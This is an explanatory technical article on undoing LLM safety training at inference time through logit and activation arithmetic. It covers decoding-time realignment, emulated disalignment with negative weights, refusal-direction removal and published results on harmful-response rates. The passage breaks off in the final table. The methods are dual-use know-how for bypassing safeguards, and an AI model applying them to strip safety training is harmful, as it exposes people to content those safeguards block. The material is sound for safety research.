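# Undoing Safety Training at Inference Time with Logit and Activation Arithmetic

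## Base models, safety training and open weights

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it in two broad stages. In the first, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, which gives a base model. In the second, it learns to follow instructions, answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests, which gives an aligned model. Anyone who can run both versions on their own machine can measure how the second stage changed the model's output, then weaken, cancel or reverse that change while the model is running. They can do this without further training, by applying simple arithmetic either to logits (the scores a model gives each possible next piece of text) or to activations (the internal numbers from which the model computes those scores).

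The technique matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training data and pipeline. They also describe release as irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later.

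### Logits and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes one logit for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Adding 1 to the last logit makes the second and third tokens tie at about 21 percent and lowers the first to 58. Adding the same number to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against any other token by e, about 2.7. Addition on logits is therefore multiplication on probabilities, and the difference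 between two models' logits is, up to a constant, the log of the ratio between their probabilities.

The software then picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

The logits come at the end of a longer computation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set it out for the transformer, the standard design of language models. At each token position the model holds a vector x, the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token. Every layer then adds to it twice:

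x̃ = x + Attention(x at this and all earlier positions)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier in the text, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into logits. (This omits details such as how the network rescales vectors between steps.) The residual stream is a running sum, and layers pass information to each other through it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that early layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them from there. Editing the stream midway therefore changes the input to every later layer, while editing the logits affects only the last step before a token is output.

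### What safety training optimises

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual training pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune the pre-trained network on good example answers. Next they have the model write pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer is better, and fit a reward model r(x, y) that scores a response y to a prompt x. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. For harmful requests, the preferred answer is typically a refusal or a safe reply. In the last phase the developers adjust the model to earn high reward without moving far from where it started:

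maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p_base)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it here, one samples responses from the new model, divides each response's probability under the new model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logs of those ratios. The result is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, explain that the model hardly changes if β is too large, and that it overfits the reward and loses coherence if β is too small.

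This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

p_aligned(y | x) = p_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective shows why the formula is optimal. For a given prompt, the objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the candidate model and the formula. The first term doesn't depend on the candidate, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the candidate equals the formula.

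Alignment reweights the base model by multiplying each response's probability, raising it if the reward is high and lowering it if the reward is low. Suppose a base model responds to some harmful request with a refusal 40 percent of the time and a harmful answer 60 percent of the time. If training multiplies the odds of refusal by 36, the aligned model refuses 96 percent of the time and gives the harmful answer 4 percent of the time. For any finite reward, this kind of training can make the harmful answer very improbable but cannot reduce its probability to zero.

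The formula also runs backwards. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log [ p_aligned(y | x) / p_base(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. The implied reward is then the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. In the example, with β set to 1, it is log(0.96/0.40), or about 0.9, for the refusal and log(0.04/0.60), or about −2.7, for the harmful answer. The gap of 3.6 is the log of 36, the factor that training applied. Anyone with both models can recover this preference without seeing the reward model or the human judgments behind it.

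How well the implied reward describes a real pair of models is partly an empirical question, because training only approximates the optimum. The ratio also requires both models to give every response some probability, a condition that *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states explicitly. In addition, the theory starts from the model after the first fine-tuning phase, but the pair a developer publishes is often the pre-trained model and the finished chat model. The ratio then reflects safety along with every other difference between the two, such as answering in dialogue form.

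Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, tested whether the log ratio still reflects safety. They took harmful queries from a public preference dataset, computed the log ratio for several published model pairs, and compared responses people had preferred with those they had rejected. The safe responses consistently scored higher than the harmful ones. The plots cover only the lowest 15 percent of scores, so the evidence is clearest for strong penalties, which are also what an attacker would want to reverse. The paper's "pre-trained" models include some that already follow instructions but have had no safety training, and "base model" here covers both kinds.

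### Removing refusal, returning to the base model and inverting alignment

People who write about "uncensored" models often run together three different results.

Removing refusal leaves most of an aligned model's trained behavior intact. When Arditi and colleagues deleted one direction from the residual stream of chat models, the models answered harmful requests instead of refusing them. Such a model still follows instructions as its developers trained it to. It has no new tendency toward harm and should still respond normally to ordinary requests, such as one for a bread recipe.

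Returning to the base model means giving the reward zero weight, which reduces the formula above to p_base. This makes refusals rarer, but it also removes the other effects of the training, including much of what made the model a useful assistant. A base model may continue a harmful request with an answer, but it may just as easily continue with more questions or a forum argument.

Inverting alignment makes a model more likely to give harmful responses than the base model was. It reverses the sign of the reward, which raises the probability of responses that training had made less likely. In the two-response example, the harmful answer has a probability of 60 percent in the base model, 4 percent in the aligned model and 98 percent after inversion at full strength. The better the training separated safe responses from harmful ones, the further inversion can shift the model toward harmful ones.

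Zhou and colleagues measured the difference on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's family of open-weight models. Across three sets of user queries, some harmful and some innocent, the aligned model gave harmful responses an average of 2.1 percent of the time, the base model 21.3 percent and the inverted combination 37.0 percent. On the innocent queries of one set, one of their two automated raters flagged none of the aligned model's responses, 5.3 percent of the base model's and 23.5 percent of the inverted model's. Removing refusals alone would not be expected to cause harmful responses to innocent questions. However, the base model was instructed to behave maliciously, both alone and inside the combination, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of inversion.

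Figures like these are attack success rates or similar measures, which give the share of requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge may be a list of phrases, a trained classifier or another language model, and the choice affects the rate. Arditi and colleagues used a phrase list that counts a response as a refusal if it contains words such as "I'm sorry". They added Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, because a response can avoid every phrase on the list and still be incoherent or harmless. Zhou and colleagues applied one judge to the response alone and another to the response together with the query. On the inverted Llama 2 model's replies to harmful queries in one dataset, the first judge classified 35.5 percent as harmful and the second 60.2 percent. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare directly, even setting aside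 how accurate each judge is.

### Text, token probabilities and weights

Which of these results a person can produce depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of access for auditors, which apply equally well to attackers. Black-box access lets a person send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and activations.

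| | Text-only service | Service that shows top token probabilities | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic on logits | No | Doubtful, since most of the scores are missing | Yes, with a second model that shares the vocabulary |
| Arithmetic on activations | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Only through the provider | Only through the provider | Yes |

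The middle column covers fewer cases than it may appear to, because the method of Zhou and colleagues needs each model's probabilities over the entire vocabulary. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a watermarking paper, surveys the documentation of commercial services and reports that they usually return probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each step, or 5 for Alibaba's Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues left open whether the top 5 would be enough. The user would also need the same kind of output from an unaligned version of the same model, which a provider has little reason to offer.

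Several providers have further restricted their token-probability output. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recounts that OpenAI restricted how this output interacts with user adjustments to the logits after researchers showed that combining the two leaked information about the model. Microsoft's documentation lists token probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same effect. Google's service stopped returning them for its Gemini 3 models, according to a reply J_Kvt received in the company forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. Anthropic's documentation for its OpenAI-compatible interface, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, marks the token-probability field as always empty.

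None of this applies to someone with the weights, who can read every logit and activation and change them before the next step. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that companies commonly put filters around a hosted model to catch harmful inputs and outputs, but that a person running the model at home can trivially switch them off. The developer also can't take back a release. OpenAI reverted an update of its hosted GPT-4o model in 2025 after outside testers found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, but it can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

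Access to weights does not make every attack practical for everyone. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk from frontier models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The possible attacks also depend on which weights a developer has published. Logit arithmetic of the kind described here needs both an aligned model and an unaligned counterpart, while editing activations needs only the aligned model.

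### How the arithmetic differs from prompts and fine-tuning

A jailbreak prompt is text written to get a harmful answer from a model. It does not change the model, and succeeds by finding an input that safety training failed to cover. Both closed and open models can be attacked this way. Arithmetic on logits or activations changes the model's computation instead of the user's request, so the user does not have to find a clever wording.

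Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The attacker collects example conversations and trains the model on them, producing a new model that anyone can copy. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary harmless datasets can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Arithmetic doesn't require fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues combined published models without training them further. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to locate the direction they removed, but they needed no harmful answers and no gradient-based training, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that fine-tuning relies on.

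Logit arithmetic saves little money compared with fine-tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning away even a fairly resistant model's safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. But logit arithmetic gives the user more control, because they can change the weight on a logit difference from one response to the next, and can set it below zero, whereas changing a fine-tuned model's level of safety requires training it again.

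Arditi and colleagues showed that deleting a direction from a running model's residual stream at every step is mathematically equivalent to a one-time edit of the weight matrices that write to the stream. A person can therefore work out the change while the model runs, build it into the weights, and share a file that needs no special software to use.

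## Blending base and aligned logits to set the strength of alignment

A developer who aligns a model has to choose β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, before knowing which value will work best. Developers usually train several models with different values and compare them, which takes a lot of compute when the models are large. Liu and colleagues introduced decoding-time realignment in 2024 to reduce the compute needed for tuning and to let practitioners adjust alignment for particular users or tasks. The method needs only one aligned model and approximates the others by blending that model's logits with those of the base model. A single number, λ, controls the strength of alignment, and anyone who can run both models can set it.

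### From a scaled reward to blended logits

Suppose the developer had trained with β/λ in place of β. A λ of 2 would halve the penalty, and a λ of 0.5 would double it. Dividing β by λ has the same effect on the optimal model as multiplying the reward by λ, so the formula for the optimum becomes

p_λ(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) · exp(λ · r(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, one still has to divide the right-hand side by its total over all possible responses.

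The exponential in this formula is exp(r/β) raised to the power λ. The aligned model that the developer already has supplies the value of exp(r/β), because its own formula makes that quantity equal to Z(x) times the ratio of the aligned to the base probability. Substituting gives

p_λ(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) · [p_aligned(y | x) / p_base(y | x)]^λ = p_base(y | x)^(1−λ) · p_aligned(y | x)^λ

Dividing by the total cancels Z(x), and the reward has also dropped out. This leaves a geometric mixture of the two models, which averages their log probabilities with weight λ on the aligned model and 1−λ on the base model.

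The total over all responses is impossible to compute, because there are far too many of them. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the same mixture to one token at a time. Multiplying powers of probabilities amounts to adding multiples of logits, so the rule becomes

next-token probabilities = softmax[λ · aligned logits + (1−λ) · base logits]

At each step the software runs both models on the text so far, blends their logits using a weight λ, draws a token and appends it to both inputs. A λ of 1 gives the aligned model and 0 gives the base model. Values above 1 approximate a model that training had pushed further from the base, and values below 0 reverse the alignment.

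### The same three tokens at four settings

In a simple example, a model receives a harmful request and its vocabulary has three possible next tokens, which begin a refusal, a compliant answer and something else, respectively.

| | Refuse | Comply | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| λ = 1 (aligned model) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| λ = 0 (base model) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

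For λ = 2, the formula squares each aligned probability and divides the result by the base probability, which gives 4.05, 0.005 and 0.0083. Dividing these by their total of about 4.063 gives the first row. For λ = 0.5, the formula takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities, which gives 0.424, 0.158 and 0.122, with a total of 0.705.

The pattern is easier to see in the odds of refusing rather than complying. Alignment raised these odds from 0.4 to 18, a factor of 45, and the blend multiplies the base odds by 45 to the power λ. The odds are about 2.7 at λ = 0.5 and 810 at λ = 2. Refusal and compliance are equally likely at a λ of about 0.24, so in this example compliance becomes more likely than refusal well before the user has removed all of the alignment.

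### Exact for whole responses, approximate for tokens

If training reached the optimum for β, the mixture over whole responses is exactly the optimum for β/λ. The token-level rule only approximates this optimum, because it renormalizes at every step by a total that depends on the text so far.

In the three-token example, the total was 0.705 at λ = 0.5 and 4.063 at λ = 2. It would have been 1 in both cases if the two models had agreed. For λ between 0 and 1, the total never exceeds 1, so dividing by it gives too much probability to responses that include points where the models disagree. For λ above 1, the total is never less than 1, so dividing by it gives those responses too little probability. There is no error when λ is exactly 0 or 1.

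Suppose, for example, that both models begin a response with word A half the time and word B half the time. They agree completely on what follows A, but after B the base model continues harmfully 90 percent of the time and the aligned model 10 percent. At λ = 0.5, the exact mixture begins with B 37.5 percent of the time, because the models' disagreement about what follows B lowers the combined probability of responses that begin with it. The token-level rule begins with B 50 percent of the time, because it chooses the first word using only the first-word probabilities, on which the models agree.

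Multiplying probabilities token by token can be a poor approximation of multiplying the probabilities of whole completions. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried both methods with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The token-by-token method favored bland completions such as "a great guy", whose individual words are plausible after either prompt, while the whole-completion method favored "Carl Sagan". They then scored the same 200 completions under a prompt that asked for a physicist and author. Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-completion product and 0.090 with the token-level one.

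Their correction, sequential Monte Carlo, generates several candidate responses in parallel, weights each to offset the token-level distortion, and periodically replaces weak candidates with copies of promising ones. For products of models, closer approximations mostly came with more accurate answers. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) tried a related correction when combining one model's answers across several lines of reasoning, and found that it mostly changed the wording rather than task performance. Neither paper tested combining a base model with its aligned version, so a direct comparison with retrained models is better evidence for that case.

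### How closely blending matched retraining

Liu and colleagues began with a task whose true reward they knew. They trained T5-small, a Google model, to summarize news articles, then aligned it with a reward that depended only on whether a summary's length fell between 40 and 50. Blended and retrained models earned similar rewards at each λ and produced similar distributions of lengths. As the length reward rose, the quality of the summaries fell, which shows why a developer would want to test several alignment strengths.

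A more realistic test used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model fitted to human preferences. It compared blends of the base model and one aligned model, trained with β = 0.1, at values of λ from 0.5 to 10 with separate models trained from scratch at the corresponding penalties. Google's PaLM 2 judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. The blended and retrained models had similar win rates, even above λ = 1, and both sets of results showed that a penalty weaker than β = 0.1 would have produced better summaries.

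The results were less favorable on a second measure, which counted how often a model gave the human-preferred summary of a pair a higher average log probability per token. The blended and retrained models were close at small λ but diverged as λ rose. The paper attributes the gap to extrapolation, since the blended logits no longer lie between those of the base and aligned models when λ is above 1. Weakening alignment uses λ between 0 and 1, where the approximation is most accurate.

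The method also served its intended purpose of finding a better compromise on alignment strength without a full series of training runs. Liu and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, and scored the blends on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The score was near its peak at λ = 1 and only slightly lower at 0.5, so they retrained the model at the penalty corresponding to 0.5. The retrained model averaged 7.23 on MT-Bench against the original's 7.37, but it did better at mathematics and scored higher overall on a public leaderboard of standard tests.

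*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to image generators, which turn noise into a picture through many small steps. It blends the two models' predictions at each step. For λ between 0 and 1, average scores for image quality and fit to the prompt differed from those of retrained models by less than 0.5 percent. This somewhat overstates how closely the method matches retraining, because the scores vary little to begin with. On one of the measures, the median error was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Accuracy fell when λ was above 1, as it had for text. In a model that had overfitted its reward, a small λ restored much of the lost image detail and style. Each alignment run for the larger of the two generators tested took about 336 GPU hours, so training once instead of at ten different strengths would use about 90 percent fewer GPU hours.

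### A fraud request at falling and rising λ

The paper on decoding-time realignment includes one safety demonstration, in which Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card at different values of λ. At λ = 1, the model advised against it and warned of legal consequences. At λ = 1/6, it said it did not support crime, then gave a general overview. At λ = 0, it began listing steps. The answer at λ = 0 was fluent because the "base" model had already learned to follow instructions and lacked only the later training on human preferences.

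This example shows only one response to one prompt at each setting, and the paper doesn't report the rate of harmful answers as a function of λ, so the example illustrates the effect without measuring it. Still, the intermediate response shows that a blend can keep the language of a refusal after it has stopped refusing. A judge that looks only for phrases of disapproval could count such an answer as safe.

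At λ = 10 the response still warned against fraud, but words ran together and capital letters appeared in odd places. Coherence failed at a lower λ in another demonstration, where PaLM 2 had to rewrite arguments about student debt as prose without adding anything. At λ = 0.011 it added claims of its own, at 2 it kept to the arguments, and at 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters.

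The breakdown probably has two causes. First, a large λ imitates training with a very small penalty, and a model trained that way would overfit the reward. Liu and colleagues explain the word-for-word copying this way. Second, extrapolation magnifies differences between the two models' probabilities for very unlikely tokens. The blend multiplies the aligned probability by the ratio of aligned to base probability raised to the power λ−1, which is the ninth power at λ = 10.

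*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how extreme such ratios can be. In a sentence that should have continued with "1961", a large model gave the junk token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion. A small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion, lower by a factor of about 37,500. Suppose an aligned model and its base gave a junk token those same probabilities in the three-token example. At λ = 2 it would appear about once in 36,000 draws. At a λ of roughly 3.2 it would become more likely than the refusal, and at 10 it would be almost certain. Li and colleagues compared models of very different sizes, which probably disagree more than a model and its own aligned version. To exclude such junk tokens, they considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's top choice.

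### What blending costs

Blending runs two models for every token, so it doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Two 7-billion-parameter models stored at 16 bits per parameter take up about 28 gigabytes instead of 14. For their demonstration, Liu and colleagues loaded both Zephyr models compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which cuts the total to about 7 gigabytes.

Averaging the two models' weights instead of their logits leaves a single model to run, but it performed worse. A developer can use the blend to find a good λ, then retrain once at that value and run only the resulting model. For a user who only wants weaker alignment, running both models is a modest burden with small models and more of an obstacle with the largest ones.

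### Where the formula came from

Researchers were adding and subtracting logits before they connected the practice to alignment. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered a model with two others, an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text:

softmax[base logits + α · (expert logits − anti-expert logits)]

If one unaligned model serves as both the base and the anti-expert, and its aligned version serves as the expert, this is the realignment formula with α in place of λ. The original experts were copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on comments labeled toxic or nontoxic. On 10,000 innocuous prompts, steering reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 52 to about 13 percent, with some loss of fluency. The same paper made text more positive or more negative by changing only the sign of α, so the arithmetic could push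 a model in either direction from the start.

Li and colleagues' contrastive decoding subtracts a small model's log probabilities from a large model's to suppress faults that are more common in small models, such as repetition. It was meant to improve prose and involved no safety training.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, connected this arithmetic to the implied reward. They added the implied reward from a pair of small models to a large base model's log probabilities, using the same token-by-token approximation. They also noted that any tuned model is the exact optimum for its own implied reward, whatever the training method. The λ formula therefore has a definite meaning for any pair of models, even where its result differs from what retraining would produce.

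Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested the same combination of large and small models more widely. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair to steer the 70-billion-parameter base model, which closed 88 percent of the gap to Meta's chat model, averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. The share of toxic responses on one benchmark fell from 67 percent to zero. In this test, mathematical skill transferred less completely than safe behavior did. The steered model solved 32 percent of problems, while the chat model solved 52 percent.

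### Later work

The method had become standard enough that the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) listed blending with a reference model's logits as a family of techniques for controlling alignment during generation. Later papers have mainly tried to reduce the computation it needs or make it more selective.

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to match the blended probabilities, producing a single ordinary model with a chosen λ built in. They started from a small reasoning model and a version that other developers had improved with 3,800 GPU hours of further training. After 200 short training steps toward a blend at λ = 1.5, their model solved 41 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30 percent for the starting model and 37.5 percent for the improved one. It also wrote shorter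 solutions than either. At λ = 10, the gain in accuracy on that competition disappeared.

They also built a single model with an adjustable λ. They copied its lowest layer and trained only the copy on human preferences. They then ran the input through both the original and the new path and blended the two sets of logits. This avoids storing a second full model but doubles the memory the model uses to keep track of the text so far. A developer who releases such a model also releases the unaligned version and the control for switching to it.

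The same paper shows that stronger alignment involves tradeoffs. As λ rose from 0 to 2 in the adjustable version of Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 82 to 66 percent, while a measure of truthfulness rose from 56 to 61. A user may therefore have a good reason to turn alignment down that is unrelated to harmful requests.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the original two-model blend at λ = 2 on four newer models. On Arena-Hard, a test in which another model judges the answers, the blend beat ordinary preference training for three of the four. The win rate rose from 45.5 to 58 percent for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 15.6 to 9.9 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a second test, the paper prints identical scores for two different models, possibly a copying error, so those results are harder to use.

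Other researchers use the arithmetic to add safety to models that lack it. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) blends the logits of a small safety-trained model into those of another model for the first few tokens of a response, then the other model finishes alone. Most of its pairs had different vocabularies, so a shared vocabulary is convenient but not required. It blends six tokens by default, but one mathematics model needed 20 because with six it tended to begin with a refusal and then comply. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) examines a 2025 scheme that uses the aligned model only at tokens where the base model is uncertain. Aligning during generation improved performance over the unaligned base model for some combinations of models and tasks and reduced it for others.

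## Reversing the blend: emulated disalignment

The blending formula still works when λ is negative. Zhou and colleagues developed this case in 2024 and called it emulated disalignment. Disalignment is their word for training a model to earn as little safety reward as possible. Their method emulates that training by combining the outputs of an existing base model and an existing aligned model, which they describe as using the aligned model to make the base model more harmful. Anyone who can use the method already has a base model that answers many harmful requests unaided, so its importance depends on how much more harmful the combination is than the base model alone.

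### Minimizing the implied reward

Disalignment keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the base model but reverses the sign of the reward. With the implied reward in place of the unknown original, the problem becomes

maximise: average of −α · log [ p_aligned(y | x) / p_base(y | x) ] − KL(p ‖ p_base)

The positive number α sets how strongly the model favors low-reward responses. The penalty strength β does not appear because Zhou and colleagues absorb it into the reward. The term log Z(x) again drops out.

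This has the same form as the original alignment problem, so it has the same kind of solution, the base probability times the exponential of the reward:

p_disaligned(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) · exp(−α · log [ p_aligned(y | x) / p_base(y | x) ]) = p_base(y | x)^(1+α) / p_aligned(y | x)^α

This is the blending formula with λ = −α. The software multiplies the base model's logits by 1+α and subtracts α times the aligned model's logits. When α is 0, the result is the unchanged base model. When α is 1, the base model's odds between any two responses are divided by the factor that alignment multiplied them by.

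The derivation is exact for whole responses, but the software again has to work one token at a time, which weakens the reversal. In the earlier example, both models begin with word A or word B equally often and disagree only about what follows B. Exact reversal at α = 1 would begin with B 89 percent of the time, because the responses that alignment suppressed begin with B. The token-level rule begins with B 50 percent of the time. It continues harmfully after B in almost every case, but the other half of its responses begin with A, and the reversal doesn't change what follows A.

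### The three tokens below zero

Negative values of λ extend the table for the three-token example, in which the aligned model refused 90 percent of the time:

| | Refuse | Comply | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (base model) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| λ = −0.5 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| λ = −1 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

For λ = −1, the formula squares each base probability and divides by the aligned one, giving 0.044, 5 and 1.8, which total about 6.84. The odds of refusing rather than complying fall from 0.4 to 0.009, a factor of 45, the same factor by which alignment had raised them.

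Compliance rises more slowly than refusal falls because reversal also favors the "other" token. Alignment had made compliance 10 times less likely and the "other" token 6 times less likely. Compliance is 5 percent in the aligned model and 50 percent in the base model, and full-strength reversal raises it to only 73 percent.

### The main experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. In two pairs, both models came from the same developer: Llama 2 with its chat version, and Mistral 7B with its instruction-following version. The other two pairs were Llama 1 with Vicuna, a chat model built on it to imitate ChatGPT, and Alpaca with Beaver. Alpaca follows instructions but has no safety training, and Beaver adds that training. Of the four aligned models, the paper singles out Llama 2's chat version as explicitly optimized for safety.

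The researchers drew 200 harmful and 200 innocent queries from each of three public collections. Of the two automated judges, OpenAI's moderation tool received only the response, while Llama Guard also received the query. The researchers sampled every response five times with different random seeds, which averages out chance variation in sampling but not the effects of which queries and models they chose. They picked one α for each model family by trial and error on fewer than 50 harmful queries of their own.

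In the combination, the base model received an instruction to behave maliciously and the aligned model received its default prompt. Zhou and colleagues compared the combination with each model alone under the malicious instruction. They also ran a control without a safety-trained model, which applied the same formula to two sets of outputs from the base model, one produced when it was told to be malicious and the other when it was told to be helpful and harmless.

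Average percentages of responses that the judges flagged as harmful:

| Family | Aligned model | Base model | Control | Emulated disalignment | Ratio to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2.1 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 37.0 | 1.7 |
| Mistral | 11.1 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| Alpaca | 9.0 | 27.4 | 47.5 | 57.6 | 2.1 |

Emulated disalignment had the highest rate in 43 of the 48 subsets formed by combining the four families, three collections, two kinds of query and two judges. All five exceptions involved harmful queries scored by the moderation tool. The control had the highest rate in four of these, and the maliciously instructed Mistral chat model had the highest in the fifth.

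### Whether harmfulness doubles

The method nearly doubles the average harmfulness of base models across the four families, from 20.9 to 38.4 percent, a factor of 1.8. Zhou and colleagues say it doubles harmfulness, but only the Alpaca pair reaches a factor of two.

That figure combines two quite different results. Separating the queries and averaging over families, collections and judges gives:

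| | Base model | Control | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | 33% | 42% | 47% |
| Innocent queries | 9% | 18% | 30% |

The rate grows by a factor of about 1.4 on harmful queries, and by less than 1.5 in every family, but it more than triples on innocent queries. Someone seeking help with a harmful request would therefore gain much less over the base model than the word "doubles" suggests.

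The derivation does not predict the large effect on innocent queries. For an ordinary question, alignment mostly rewards helpfulness, so reversing it should mostly produce unhelpful answers. Zhou and colleagues attribute the harm to the malicious instruction, which tends to make the base model begin with a few harmful words even when the question is innocent. Both models then condition on those words. The aligned model gives harmful continuations a lower probability than the base model does, so the subtraction makes them more likely.

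*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports a measurement that fits this account. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B was about 1.8 at the first tokens of a response and fell to about 0.5 later. The subtraction is therefore strongest at the start of the response, and a harmful opening then leads the model to continue in the same way.

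The rates are also weak evidence of how dangerous the responses were. The judges flagged the sample responses printed in the paper for harassment, hate and violence. These flags mark text as offensive or unsafe, but they don't show whether an answer to a technical request would be correct or usable.

### What the aligned model adds

A maliciously instructed base model already gave harmful responses to a third of the harmful queries. The combined models differ both in safety training and in whether they receive a malicious instruction. The control keeps a difference in instructions but leaves out the safety training, so it shows how far contrast alone can raise the rate of harmful responses.

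On harmful queries, emulated disalignment exceeds the base model by 14 points. The control accounts for 8 of them and the aligned model for the other 6. On innocent queries, the aligned model accounts for 12 of 21 points. The proportions vary by model family. For Mistral, the control barely improved on the base model, so nearly all of the gain came from the aligned model, while for Alpaca the control produced two-thirds of the gain.

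Zhou and colleagues also tried to strengthen the control by adding five examples of safe answers written by GPT-4 to its harmless prompt. This helped only slightly, and the control still performed far worse than the full method. Safety training thus seems to provide information about harmful responses that a prompt and a few examples do not. The size of the gap is less certain, because a contrast between two prompts probably shifts the logits by a different amount than a contrast between two models, so the same α may have a stronger effect in one case than in the other.

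With five examples of harmful answers in its prompt, the base model alone became about as harmful as emulated disalignment without examples. This held in all three model families tested, which did not include Alpaca. The examples were outputs of the reversed Llama 2 pair, so the test did not show that such a prompt is easy to write without emulated disalignment. But it suggests that a well-prompted base model can be similarly harmful without a second model. Adding the same examples to emulated disalignment raised its rate of harmful responses further, so the aligned model still contributed something.

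### Why harmfulness rises and then falls

As Zhou and colleagues increased α, harmfulness typically rose to a peak and then fell. The pattern appeared with both judges and in Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the printed samples, responses at higher α grew repetitive and then broke down into strings of asterisks, which contain nothing harmful for a judge to flag, so the decline did not mean that the model was becoming safe again.

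Adding a fourth token to the example reproduces the pattern. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a junk token, such as a scrap of web formatting, and the aligned model assigns it 1 in 10 million. The other three probabilities barely change.

| | Comply | Junk |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| α = 1 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
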